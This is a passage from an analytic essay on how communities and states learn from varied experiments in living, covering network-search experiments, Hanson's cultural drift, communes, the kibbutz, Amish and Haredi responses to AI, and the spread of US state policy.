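Bandit problems usually involve only a few options. A way of life combines many features, including how people work, eat, marry and bring up children, and the value of one feature often depends on the others. Sharing only meals or only childcare may leave a village worse off, even if sharing both would be a great improvement. Villagers who change one thing at a time, and keep only the changes that help, will then never discover the benefit of sharing both.

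Researchers picture such a problem as a landscape. Each point is one combination of features, similar combinations lie close together, and height represents how good a combination is. A smooth landscape has a single hill, and anyone can reach the top by always walking upwards. In a rugged landscape, which has many hills, this method may leave someone stuck on a low one.

Lazer and Friedman, in *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, simulated groups searching such landscapes, with less successful members of a network copying more successful ones. On complex problems, the networks that spread information fastest did best at first but worst in the long run, because everyone soon settled on similar solutions and nobody was left to find a better one. Slower networks searched more of the landscape. Political scientists have applied the same sort of model to states looking for good policies.

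Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested the idea on 144 students at the University of Montpellier. The students were in groups of six, and each had 72 attempts to devise a remedy for an imaginary virus by combining ingredients. Good combinations unlocked better ingredients along two separate paths. Progress beyond the third step required ingredients from both paths.

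In half of the 24 groups, all six players saw one another's results after every attempt. Derex and Boyd split each of the other 12 groups into three pairs, which worked separately for the first 36 attempts. Players then took turns visiting another pair for a few attempts before returning to their own.

| Groups that reached the third step | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| On the first path | 50% | 92% |
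| On the second path | 33% | 67% |
| On both paths | 0% | 58% |

The fully connected groups scored higher at first. But their players copied each other's successes, usually taking up a new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery, so whole groups went down one path and stayed there. On average, these groups found their best remedy after only 35 attempts. Seven of the partly connected groups completed both paths, and all seven went on to combine them.

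The visits mattered as much as the isolation, because a pair that had followed one path needed a visit to learn about the other before it could combine the two. Isolation also did not always produce variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had happened to choose the same path.

Derex and Boyd designed the task so that progress required a combination, which favoured groups that kept both paths open. In an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, players searching a map could jump from any point to any other, and the better-connected groups did better. Derex and Boyd point out that copying was easy in their game, but small isolated groups in the real world tend to lose skills. The computer also gave the students an exact score after every attempt, whereas a commune visiting its neighbours has to judge their success from what they say and how they look.

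### How often does less contact help?

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) extends Zollman's simulations to a wider range of conditions and finds that fewer links helped only when learning was especially hard: when there were few researchers, they collected little data at a time, and the two options were almost equally good. It would therefore be rash to conclude that communities should hear less about one another.

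Zollman assumed that the old treatment succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. *Is Less Really More?* (2017), the published version of the challenge, reports that the advantage of a ring of ten researchers over a fully connected group shrinks to less than two percentage points when the new treatment succeeds 51 per cent of the time, and disappears at 52.5 per cent. Larger communities also gained less from the ring. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected community found the better treatment in 99.12 per cent of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring found it in every run but took 1,977 rounds.

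That is about a hundred times as long for less than one percentage point of extra reliability. If the better option would relieve serious suffering, hardly anyone would accept the delay. Rosenstock and her co-authors conclude that cutting links is generally poor advice, since communities rarely know what kind of problem they face and usually have better ways to keep exploring. But they think transient diversity is valuable across the models. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* makes a similar argument, treating sparse networks as one of many ways to get the benefit.

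Whether a sparse or dense network works better also depends on what people do with their contacts. In simulations in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), sparse networks do better when people mainly copy one another, and dense networks do better when people mainly work out new solutions together. A well-connected group can get both benefits by collaborating first and copying later. In the simulation in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, the average payoff is highest at an intermediate number of links, although the number of innovations falls steadily as links are added.

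Many experiments in living probably fall within the range where variety helps most, because trials are few, results are noisy, and a single trial can take a generation. But the differences between ways of life are sometimes so large that people can see them without isolated experiments, as fugitives from slavery saw that freedom was better. The models give reason to keep unpopular options going while the evidence is thin, but little reason to isolate anyone once it is strong.

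### Societies without an agreed score

Every model so far assumes that people can agree about which result is better. The American philosopher Gerald Gaus applied the idea of a rugged landscape to whole societies, where people cannot agree about this. His book *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) criticizes political philosophy that first describes a perfectly just society and then asks how to get there.

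Gaus argues that anyone who compares possible societies does so from a perspective, which includes a view of which features matter and which societies are similar. Two countries may seem similar to someone who classifies societies by how they treat women, but very different to someone who classifies them by who owns the land. People also know much more about societies similar to their own than about very different ones. If the landscape is rugged, a reform that makes society more just today may lead it away from the ideal, and a step towards the ideal may make things worse for years. Nobody can see enough of the landscape from a single perspective to be sure which way to go.

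People with other perspectives can notice possibilities that one group would miss. But they often have different standards as well, so what one group considers ideal may look terrible to another. Gaus concludes, paradoxically, that only a society with many moral and religious outlooks has a reasonable hope of finding out what an ideal society would be like, but that such a society will never unite to pursue any one ideal. He therefore defends an open society, in which people who disagree about justice live under shared moral rules and learn from their disagreements.

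This puts Gaus at odds with the influential political philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose from a single standardised point of view. In a passage quoted in *How Can We do Political Philosophy?* (D'Agostino 2018), Gaus replies that there are other reasonable ways to standardise that point of view, and that they lead to different conceptions of justice.

Nobody can measure the ruggedness of the space of possible societies, so the landscape is only an analogy. Gaus (2018) complains that political philosophers are too quick to dismiss formal models as "metaphors", and this model does make a real difficulty easier to see and gives a good reason to distrust anyone who would rebuild a country from a single theory. But more disagreement isn't always better, because people need enough in common to understand one another's discoveries. Gaus's open society also needs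 a separate defence, because someone who ranks religious unity above everything else will not rate it highly.

### Hanson's case that variety has already fallen too far

Gaus thinks a diverse society can keep learning, but the economist Robin Hanson thinks the world has already lost most of the variety it needs. In his view, people owe their success as a species mainly to cultural evolution, in which groups copy behaviour from one another and from their ancestors, and behaviour that works tends to survive. He argues that this process needs enough cultures for selection to act on, and selection strong enough to keep pace with changes in cultures and their surroundings.

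Hanson thinks all of this has gone wrong. In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he says that states crushed hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures into a few hundred national ones, which then merged into a single culture led by a world elite. Selection has weakened because cultures rarely die in conditions of peace, health and wealth. Cultures also change faster from within because people admire activists who overturn old norms. Whether a change catches on has little to do with whether it helps the culture survive. Hanson calls the result cultural drift.

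*Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* compares a culture's shared norms to the features that all members of a species have in common, which improve only when some species do better than others. By this analogy, norms about marriage, parenting and status need competition between whole cultures to improve. Hanson does not think this applies to music or technology, where innovation is quick. A firm can try a new machine on its own, but one couple cannot try out a society in which nearly everyone marries at twenty.

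Hanson's main evidence is falling birth rates. He expects the world's population to shrink, innovation to stop within about a century, and fast-growing insular groups such as the Amish and Haredi Jews to replace today's dominant culture over several hundred years. He acknowledges that human-level AI could prevent the halt in innovation but doubts that it will come in time, a doubt that has become less credible since he wrote. He also thinks AI would not necessarily stop the drift, because digital minds modeled on humans would take their norms from a culture too. Others worry that AI systems that learn from their users and then advise them could make cultures still more alike.

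The forecast is the weakest part of the argument. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* points out that Charles Jones, whose economic model Hanson relies on, did not offer it as a forecast. It also quotes Robert Boyd, the co-author of the Montpellier experiment, who thinks universities and laboratories have made scientific progress less dependent on the number of people. Even the fall in birth rates may have causes unrelated to a shortage of cultures, and people who choose to have fewer children may be living as they wish.

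### Selection favours what spreads

A deeper difficulty is that selection favours whatever spreads, whether or not it is good. The long history of slavery shows that a way of life can survive without being good. Growth is no better a test, because a culture can grow by marrying girls off young or conquering its neighbours, as well as by making its members happy and attracting outsiders. Selection can weed out ways of life that destroy the groups practising them, which is useful information, but a group can't learn from it whether its way of life is just.

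Hanson's view also makes it hard to explain what would be bad about the future he predicts. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises the objection that if the Amish replace today's liberal societies, fitter cultures will have replaced less fit ones, which is how selection is supposed to work. Hanson replied that people value things about their present culture that would disappear with it, as Romans who loved Rome had reason to prevent its fall. That is a good reason for concern, but it rests on the values of the threatened culture and not on the standard of survival.

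Mill's kind of learning differs from selection on this point. He expected people to look at their neighbours' lives, judge them, and adopt what seemed better. Nobody has to starve or lose a war for people to learn this way, and they can refuse to copy a neighbour who prospers by cruelty. But their judgment is fallible, and Hanson would say that it is part of the drift.

These objections weaken Hanson's forecast more than his worry about numbers. If only a whole community can test a norm, the number of communities limits the number of tests, however free each person is. It is less clear that the world has only one culture, since countries still differ a great deal over divorce, religion and the position of women. But a fall from hundreds of thousands of cultures to a few hundred would still be a serious loss of evidence, whatever one thinks of the cultures that disappeared.

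Restoring that variety is difficult. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* notes that new communities would have to be very insular, because otherwise their children would join the majority culture. But insularity makes it harder for members to leave and for outsiders to learn from these communities. In the Montpellier experiment, the separate pairs made their largest gains only after they began visiting one another.

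## What have intentional communities shown?

Nineteenth-century Americans started hundreds of communes, and most of them broke up within a few years. Historians usually know when a commune began and ended but know much less about whether its members lived well, so most comparative research is about survival. Survival doesn't prove that a way of life is good, but it matters because nobody can learn what it is like to grow up or grow old in a community that collapses in its second year.

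### Which communes lasted

In *Commitment and Community* (1972), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared thirty American communes founded before the Civil War. She counted the nine that lasted at least twenty-five years as successes and the rest as failures. The successful communes generally asked more of their members. They were more likely to make people hand over their property for good, submit to criticism from the group, and give up ordinary marriage for celibacy or some form of group marriage. Kanter thought such demands tied people to a community, partly because people value what they have sacrificed for and partly because they would lose so much by leaving.

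The anthropologist Richard Sosis (2000) studied a larger sample of 200 communes. The secular ones dissolved at up to four times the yearly rate of the religious ones, according to an *Economist* article quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias. For example, if 4 per cent of religious communes and 16 per cent of secular ones dissolved each year, about two thirds of the religious communes would remain after ten years, but only about one in six of the secular ones.

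Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested whether a theory known as costly signalling explains why some communes last longer than others. A commune that shares its work and income has to keep out people who would rather live off the others. Strict rules should discourage these freeloaders, because someone who believes that God forbids meat will accept a meatless diet more easily than someone who joined for the free food. Sosis and Bressler collected data on the restrictions and rituals that 83 communes had imposed on their members. Religious communes with more restrictions lasted longer, but the number of restrictions made no difference in secular communes.

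This is hard to explain with the simplest version of the theory, since a ban on meat should deter freeloaders whoever imposes it. Sosis concludes that members also have to believe the rules are sacred. A secular commune has to justify its dress code with arguments, which its members can dispute. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a group that already trusts its leaders can impose rules that would split a weaker group.

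Bader, Mencken and Parker, in *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, found a different pattern among 454 modern American communes. After they controlled for other factors, religion had no significant direct effect on which communes survived in the years after 1995, but population, age and land ownership did. Communes may have changed since the nineteenth century, but the method may also explain part of the difference. If religion helps communes survive their early years, comparing communes of the same age will hide much of that help.

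A commune provides the best evidence about a way of life when its members can question the rules and leave easily, but in the nineteenth century such communes seem to have broken up the soonest.

### New Harmony

Two communal groups lived in succession in the village of New Harmony, Indiana. The Harmonists, German Pietists who followed the preacher George Rapp, began building it in 1814. They practised celibacy, held their property in common and did well from farming and manufacturing. When they decided to move back to Pennsylvania, Robert Owen bought the village and in 1825 invited almost anyone to move there. About 800 people arrived within months, but too few had the skills that the farms and workshops needed, and Owen was away for much of the first year. The residents adopted full equality early in 1826, then kept rewriting their rules and splitting into smaller groups. By the middle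 of 1827 the experiment was over and Owen had lost a large part of his fortune. The Harmonists' community in Pennsylvania lasted until the early twentieth century.

Both groups shared property in the same houses and on the same fields, so common ownership alone can't explain the collapse. But the Harmonists also had a shared faith, a strict leader and years of practice. Owen's recruits lacked these, and nobody can tell which lack mattered most. Josiah Warren, a musician who had lived at New Harmony, concluded that the demand for unity had set people against one another. He later helped start villages in which people kept their own property and made as few joint decisions as possible. Warren may have been wrong about the cause, but taking part in the trial changed his mind about how to live.

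### Equal sharing on the kibbutz

The kibbutz is a much better test than New Harmony, because hundreds of communities in Israel tried nearly the same thing for most of a century. Young immigrants, many of them socialists from Eastern Europe, set up the first one, Degania, in 1910. By 1995 there were 268 kibbutzim with about 120,000 members, 2.6 per cent of the country's Jewish population. Traditionally, a kibbutz pooled everyone's income and divided it equally, whatever work each member did. Members ate in a communal dining hall and did not even own their houses, and until the 1970s their children lived in separate quarters. For many years kibbutz members had a higher standard of living than the average Israeli.

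Standard economics suggests that such an arrangement should unravel, because skilled people could earn more elsewhere, people with poor prospects would want to join, and anyone could shirk. Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, explains its long survival by treating equal sharing as a kind of insurance. The founders were young and similar, and nobody yet knew who would earn a lot and who would fall ill, so nearly everyone gained from agreeing to share. Sharing becomes harder to sustain once the high earners know who they are and can leave.

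Kibbutzim dealt with this partly by screening newcomers through long trial periods and partly by making it expensive to leave. As Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine, "you can take your brain with you, but you can't take your house", because a member who left lost any claim to the common property.

A simplified version of his model shows how much common property a kibbutz needs. Suppose that half the members could earn *h* outside and the other half only *l*, that they produce the same amounts inside the kibbutz, and that the common property brings in *r* a year per member. Equal sharing gives everyone (*h* + *l*)/2 + *r*, so the high earners will stay only if

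*r ≥ (h − l)/2*

Suppose half the members of a kibbutz could earn 12 outside and the other half 6. To share equally without giving the high earners a reason to leave, the kibbutz needs its property to bring in at least 3 per member. If the yield falls to 1, it has only 10 per member to share, and the high earners can get 12 by leaving. It can keep them by paying them 12 and everyone else 8. The shares are then unequal, but the low earners still get 2 more than they would outside.

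In the late 1980s, a government programme against inflation unexpectedly left many heavily indebted kibbutzim poorer, some much more so than others. New regulations also stopped them from borrowing from one another, so each had to rely on its own wealth. Over 20 per cent of members left their kibbutz between 1983 and 1995, and the leavers had more education and skill than those who stayed. Wealthier kibbutzim lost fewer people and later stayed more equal. By the mid-2000s, 39 kibbutzim had made no change, 64 still shared most income but allowed some differences in pay, and 110 let members keep most of their earnings above a shared safety net.

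Kibbutzim in the more socialist of the two main federations were almost 20 percentage points more likely to keep equal sharing, so conviction mattered too. But Abramitzky found that wealth explained more of the variation in equality than ideology did, and that ideology had no important effect on how many people left. Ideology is harder to measure than debt, which may make its influence look smaller than it was.

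Kibbutzim adopted market wages at different times, which gave researchers a comparison group, something communes rarely offer. Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues (2022) used this timing in *The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior* to study how the change affected members. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Capitalist Kibbutz* (2022), they report that it improved living conditions and the work ethic. Even older and less educated members supported it, although they were likely to have the lowest incomes in the kibbutz. They may have accepted a smaller share because the total had grown. Members also became less likely to vote for left-wing parties. Women's support for equality fell, while men's support for mutual responsibility rose.

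The reform also affected how much schooling young people got. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Abramitzky and Victor Lavy suggest that this was partly because education now paid off financially. Under equal sharing, the kibbutz had relied on members feeling that they owed it to the community to study.

The history of the kibbutzim is evidence against both the most confident skeptics of communal living and its most confident supporters. Communities of several hundred people maintained full sharing for generations in a modern economy, which many economists would not have predicted. But the founders had hoped that kibbutz life would produce a new kind of person, who put the group first, and many of their descendants left or asked to be paid for their work.

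The history of the kibbutz does not settle whether equal sharing is a better way to live for people who can keep it going. An engineer who leaves for a higher salary shows that she prefers her life outside, but those who stayed may have been losing something they had good reason to value. The change in members' attitudes is also ambiguous. They may have learned that unequal pay works better, or they may have come to approve of the system they lived under, as their parents had. In *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, Abramitzky writes that his grandmother founded a kibbutz, his uncle spent his whole adult life in one, and his mother grew up in one and left.

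### How an Amish church decides on a technology

Most kibbutzim gave up equal sharing under financial pressure. The Amish, a Christian group in North America known for horse-drawn buggies and plain dress, try to choose which changes they accept. Each of the about 2,600 Amish churches in the United States makes its own decisions about technology, Erik German reports in *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026).

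An Amish decision about a technology often begins when a member tries it. A builder might buy a cell phone, and for a while nobody forbids it. Other members and the ministers watch and discuss how it affects family life, work and visiting. Eventually the church may write a rule into its *Ordnung*, the code that binds every member. Front Porch Republic's *Steel-Manning the Amish* describes the scholar Donald Kraybill's view that the Amish accept some technologies, reject others and bargain over the rest. One such bargain lets members pay for a ride in a car but not own one.

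Ems's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* draws on three years of research in Amish communities and describes one settlement's compromise over cell phones. About a hundred construction crews left the settlement every day and needed to make calls from the road, and many members already had cell phones. Several ministers wanted them to give the phones up, because private messages could lead to affairs and smartphones to pornography. The compromise was the "black-box phone", a landline telephone that connects to the cellular network and draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It is deliberately too bulky to carry around, and it cannot send texts. The crew shares it, and everyone nearby can hear the call.

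This is a good way to learn some things that a single household can't test, such as whether neighbours visit one another more when nobody has a telephone at home. Since each church decides separately, it can also look at what happened in neighbouring churches. The process relies on some disobedience, though. Ems repeatedly met people who owned cell phones that their church prohibited, and one minister had a smartphone and a Facebook account. Ems does not regard this as hypocrisy, since families and churches keep discussing such choices without always writing them into the rules. The disobedience also means that somebody knows what a forbidden device is like to live with.

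But the Amish test technologies against a way of life they have already chosen. A church may discover that telephones reduce visiting without asking whether its members would be better off with more schooling and fewer visits. Ems, who admires the method, notes that Amish children receive relatively little formal education, that gender roles are strict, and that shunning can be devastating for people the church has expelled.

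### "Amistics" for everyone else

The novelist Neal Stephenson coined the word "Amistics" in *Seveneves* (2015) for the choices a culture makes about which technologies to live with. In *Why We Need Amistics for AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024), Brian Boyd argues that communities should make such choices about AI. He thinks most debate about AI ethics starts with the wrong idea of who "we" are. AI companies claim to speak for humanity and many of their critics for the oppressed, but people mostly work with their friends, neighbours and congregations to decide how to live. Boyd wants these groups to decide first what sort of life they want, then which kinds of AI would serve it, and to give up the rest.

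His most persuasive example is a phone-free childhood, which is hard for one family to try because the child can complain that everyone else has a phone. If the parents of the child's friends all refuse to buy phones too, that complaint is no longer true, so a dozen families can try it much more easily.

Boyd also suggests that researchers build several AIs, each trained in a single tradition such as Orthodox Judaism or classical liberalism, instead of trying to build one wise enough for everybody. The AIs could discuss disputed questions under the guidance of human representatives. A chatbot would decline to answer some moral questions until it knew which tradition the user wanted an answer from. This could preserve differences that a single adviser would blur. But traditions change because their members disagree and try things, and members might do less of both if they could get an approved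 answer in seconds.

Boyd acknowledges a more basic difficulty, which is that many decisions fall to groups that are not cohesive enough to make them. A school superintendent serves families who want incompatible things from AI, and neighbours have no *Ordnung* to bind them. Boyd hopes that people will rebuild communities that can decide together, but that would take much longer than chatbots took to spread. Berkman Klein Center's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024) quotes Ethan Zuckerman asking for something more modest, an "Amish-inspired conversation" about whether the changes AI brings are worth the drawbacks.

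### Communities that refuse or limit AI

The Amish have not yet decided what to do about AI. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* reports that Marcus Yoder of the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center thinks fewer than half of the roughly 40,000 Amish people in Holmes County, Ohio, have internet access. He thinks fewer than a tenth of those with access have tried generative AI, which would be under 2,000 people.

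Those who do use it mostly write business emails, check contracts or make spreadsheets. Harrison Dupré reports in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that none of the people German interviewed had a smartphone, so they could hardly use a chatbot outside work. One nineteen-year-old said he couldn't lie in bed asking it things, because at home he was riding a horse or feeding chickens. But a ban on smartphones doesn't keep AI out altogether. When Lewis Wengerd, whose church bans them, needed to research an excavating machine, he rang ChatGPT's toll-free number from his flip phone.

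The same loophole has alarmed the leaders of strictly Orthodox, or Haredi, Jews. Many Haredim use "kosher" phones that have no browser or a filtered one, but AI services that work by text message can reach these phones too. On 4 January 2026, the elders of four Hasidic dynasties and of more than a dozen religious colleges met in Lakewood, New Jersey. Keene reports in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* that they planned a communal fast and discussed promoting phones that block such services.

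The rabbis worried that people who got used to an agreeable chatbot would cope badly with friction at home. They also objected that Torah study is supposed to be toil, and that someone who gets a commentary at the push of a button misses its purpose. "It's not just end result. It's the process," one leader told Keene. This is close to Mill's argument that people develop their faculties only by using them, although Mill would also have wanted people to judge the rabbis' rules for themselves.

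Few Haredim seem to follow a complete ban. The Lakewood meeting did not bind other communities, and some Haredi groups mocked it (Byron, *The Jewish Case Against AI*, 2026). In May 2026 the leader of the Satmar Hasidim was still urging his followers to avoid phones with preinstalled AI apps. The Skver Hasidim of New Square, New York, banned AI in 2023 "in any shape and form, even by phone", according to JTA. Within a few days, a member of the Chabad movement built Kosher.Chat, a filtered chatbot meant to respect the Skver court's concerns (Pardes, *Hasidic approaches to AI*, 2025).

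In an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University, 94 per cent of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least once a week, and two thirds asked it about religious law (NEWSru.co.il, *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ*, 2026). The survey may well have missed the people least likely to be online, so the true share could be much lower. The same article describes Rav Dicta, a chatbot that answers from rabbinic literature and resembles the tradition-specific AI that Boyd proposed. Chabad representatives suggested it to Moshe Koppel, whose organisation built it, and he says it should not replace a living rabbi.

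The Ger Hasidim in Israel have tried a compromise more like the black-box phone. Spiriton (2026) reports in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* that their leaders forbid open-ended conversation with AI, even for work, but permit limited, filtered use of tools that produce a technical result without a chat. The rule targets what they fear most, an adviser who does not share the community's outlook. It is hard to enforce. When Spiriton's news organisation, Shomrim, tested a computer with the strictest filter in the Haredi city of Bnei Brak, within minutes the AI was discussing theologies that deny God and encouraging a supposed student to join the army. One Haredi man said several of his friends had removed strict filters because they got in the way of work.

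Malki, who is 21 and grew up in an insular Hasidic community, told Spiriton that AI had helped her leave it. She had learned to think of the outside world as monstrous and was afraid to contact the organisations that help people leave, so she asked a chatbot about jobs, relationships and how to tell her parents. Rabbis have reason to see this as a threat. But if more members of such communities know what other lives are like, their decisions to stay will be better evidence about the life they have chosen. That evidence would be weaker if they all learned about the alternatives from the same few chatbots.

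## Do federal states learn from one another's policies?

A state can try out a rule on far more people than a commune or a church can, and other states can watch what happens.

The description of states as policy "laboratories" comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Oklahoma required anyone who made and sold ice to hold a licence, and Ernest Liebmann did not have one. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that making ice was an essentially private business and that a legislature could not limit the number of people in it, which stopped Oklahoma's experiment. Brandeis wrote that a "single courageous State" could "serve as a laboratory" and try new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country". The Court never overruled the decision, but according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*,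 later rulings giving legislatures broad authority have effectively superseded it.

Brandeis claimed only that one state can try something without endangering the others. People who call the states "laboratories of democracy" usually also expect states to try new policies, other states to watch, and the policies that work best to spread.

### Why a governor might wait

A community can avoid a failed policy by letting its neighbour try it first, and a governor who waits may also improve her chances of re-election. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, applied this reasoning to politicians seeking re-election and found that this incentive to wait makes them less willing to experiment. Re-election is also all or nothing, so a governor who is well ahead in the polls gains little from a successful experiment, while a failed one could lose her the election. A governor who is far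 behind has less to lose.

Bernecker, Boyer and Gathmann (2021), in *The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation*, tested such reasoning on American states' welfare reforms from 1978 to 2007. Governors with strong electoral support experimented less than those with little support, and governors who could not run again experimented more than those seeking another term. Both patterns held after the researchers controlled for ideology, the state legislature and learning from other states. The first pattern fits poorly with the idea of states as policy laboratories, because popular governors are probably the best placed to carry through an unfamiliar policy.

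Political ambition can encourage states to experiment. *On the Incentives to Experiment in Federations* (2005) models state politicians who hope for federal office and use new policies to show voters how able they are. In that model, a federation may innovate more often than a country with a single government.

A central government can test a policy in a few areas, as Cai and Treisman (2007) point out in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, although Brandeis's remark suggests that it has to experiment on the whole country at once. The paper cites a 2003 survey that counted well over 100 local pilot schemes in Britain in five years, including financial incentives to stay in school in 15 areas and anti-smoking initiatives in 26. The survey included a warning that the government might run out of places that were not already part of a trial.

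Cai and Treisman then compare the two systems in a model of elections. Suppose a country has three districts and a new policy has a 10 per cent chance of working. Each year a district uses the policy, it gains 1 if the policy works and loses 1 if it doesn't, while the old policy brings 0. A district that tries the new policy can expect to lose 0.8 in the first year and gain 0.1 in the second, when it will keep the policy only if it worked, so no district would volunteer. But a candidate for national office needs to win only two districts. She can win by promising to try the policy in the third district and let the other two copy it if it works, which is worth 0.1 to each of them, even though the country as a whole can expect to lose 0.5.

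On this reasoning, separate states experiment too little and central governments usually experiment too much. The model treats every government as a single actor that keeps its promises, which makes both systems look better than they are. It also shows that the third district never agreed to be experimented on, which a count of experiments leaves out.

Kollman, Miller and Page (2000), in *Decentralization and the Search for Policy Solutions*, leave elections aside and model a federation whose units search for good policies in parallel, then combine what they find. The advantage of searching this way first grows and then shrinks as problems get harder. One competent office can solve an easy problem alone, and on a very hard one the units presumably find too little worth combining. Cai and Treisman object that a central government could also order fifty offices to search separately, so the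 result is about how to search, not who should govern.

Researchers also disagree about whether independent states would try different policies. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, argues that they can, because each state learns more from a trial that nobody else is running than from repeating its neighbour's. Cai and Treisman expect states to all choose whichever experiment looks most promising, while a central government would pilot several.

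### Policies too different to copy

States that experiment may still choose policies of little use to other states. Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, model two states with different ideal policies, such as a more and a less redistributive version of a health reform. Each state picks a version and then decides whether to invest in making it work. The investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability *p*, and success raises the policy's value by 1. Afterwards each state can keep its own version or adopt its neighbour's, but a version far from its ideal is worth less to it.

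If the states wanted to do as well as possible together, each would choose a version somewhat closer to its neighbour's ideal, so that a success would be easier to copy. Let *h* be the distance between the two ideals, and let the cost of a poor fit be half the square of the distance. Each state should then move towards the other by

*p(1 − p)h*

States that look after only themselves never do this, and over a middle range of differences they do the reverse. Each moves away from the other by

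*(k − p(1 − p)) / (p²h) − h/2*

A state may choose a policy its neighbour dislikes so that the neighbour can't simply wait and copy it. The neighbour then has to run its own experiment, and the first state may learn from the result.

Suppose the two states' ideal policies are 0.5 apart, the chance of success is one half and the investment costs 0.3. The best plan would put their actual policies 0.25 apart, but the states choose policies 0.8 apart. A state that copies its neighbour's successful policy then loses about 0.21 from poor fit, instead of 0.07. If the states were identical, one would experiment and the other would wait, so the problem would remain. In this example, the two states do best when their ideals are about 0.63 apart, which is just far enough for both to experiment without distorting their policies.

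The more believable part of the argument is that no state has much reason to make its policy easy to copy. It is hard to picture a legislature choosing an awkward policy just so that its neighbours have to run their own trials.

Callander and Harstad's remedy is a central government that eventually imposes one policy on every state, but only after the states have experimented. States then compete to have their own version chosen, which gives them a reason to experiment and to pick something the median voter could accept. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), Callander calls this a "clumsy central government" and says central guidance would get more out of the states' experiments without usurping their power. But a state whose own policy worked might have to give it up for its neighbour's, and Mill would have added that one policy is unlikely to suit everybody.

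### How laws have spread between American states

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, tracked 602 laws across the 48 contiguous states from the 1950s to 2020. Many of these laws affect how people live, since the most common subjects were education, abortion, health, crime and intoxication.

For each year and each state that had not yet adopted a law, DellaVigna and Kim checked whether the states that already had it included an unusual number of similar ones. If 16 states have a law and five of them are among the 15 nearest to Ohio, Ohio scores near 0, because chance would produce about that many. If ten of the 16 are among the nearest 15, Ohio scores almost 1. They calculated these scores for several kinds of similarity and estimated how well each score predicted adoption.

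| Kind of similarity | Earlier estimate | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.36 (1970s) | 0.42 |
| Population and economy | 0.23 (1980s) | 0.20 |
| Republican share of the vote | 0.10 (1970s) | 0.48 |
| Same party in full control of the state government | no consistent effect | 0.64 |

An estimate of 0.64 means that a score of 1 nearly doubles the odds of adoption compared with a score of 0. A state with a 5 per cent chance of adopting a law in a given year at a score of 0 would have a chance of about 9 per cent at a score of 1.

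Until the 1990s, location was the best predictor of which states would adopt a policy. This fits the idea that states learn from one another's experiments, since legislators probably hear most about the states next door. But neighbouring states also compete for the same businesses and face similar problems, so they might pass the same laws without learning from one another. Since 2000, the best predictor has been party control. DellaVigna and Kim illustrate the change with an imaginary law that California introduces in 2000. The law spreads mainly through the West under the 1990s pattern, but under the 2010s pattern it spreads along the Pacific coast and to the Northeast, and Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it.

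To test whether voters in Republican and Democratic states simply want different things now, DellaVigna and Kim added measures of voters' opinions and of migration between states. The estimate for the Republican vote fell from 0.41 to 0.29, but the one for party control hardly changed, from 0.58 to 0.55. They also studied states where one party took full control after divided government. From 1990 to 2020, a state was about two percentage points more likely to adopt a law that leaned the party's way after such a takeover, but no more likely to adopt a neutral one. Before 1990, takeovers had no detectable partisan effect.

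The history of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, shows how people can lose out because of this. The Affordable Care Act offered to pay states the full cost of covering newly eligible adults until 2016, and 90 per cent after that. Republican states tended to hold back, although a larger share of their people would have benefited. When Medicaid began in 1966, 26 states joined within a year and 37 within two, and the way a state voted did not predict when it joined.

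Legislators may still pay attention to results. DellaVigna and Kim could not measure how well most of the laws worked, and a legislator can reasonably prefer evidence from states that share her aims. But in a smaller set of laws whose effects economists had estimated, they found that party came to matter more for the spread of both effective and ineffective laws. Laws spread faster than they used to, though the share that reaches more than 20 states within ten years has not grown.

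### The organisations behind state laws

The size and wealth of a state did not predict whether it would be among the first to adopt a law. This is surprising if each legislature has to do its own research, but less so if others do it. In *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, Tyler and Gerken (2021) argue that admirers of the laboratory idea never explained how states overcome scarce resources, poor incentives and the temptation to free-ride. They answer that networks of outside organisations, such as interest groups, often do much of the work for them.

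A national network can overcome the free-rider problem because a success in one state helps it in others. But it may want its law to spread whatever the results, and if it gives a dozen states the same draft, they will be testing only one idea. DellaVigna and Kim mention the American Legislative Exchange Council, which supplies legislators with "copy-and-paste" bills, as one possible reason party has become so important.

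Tyler and Gerken argue that if networks produce the experiments, judges who want more experiments should set fair rules for competition between networks and stop trying to protect the states' autonomy. This may be good advice for getting new policies tried, but a state's autonomy also lets its residents reject an experiment that a national organisation has designed for them.

### China's pilot programmes

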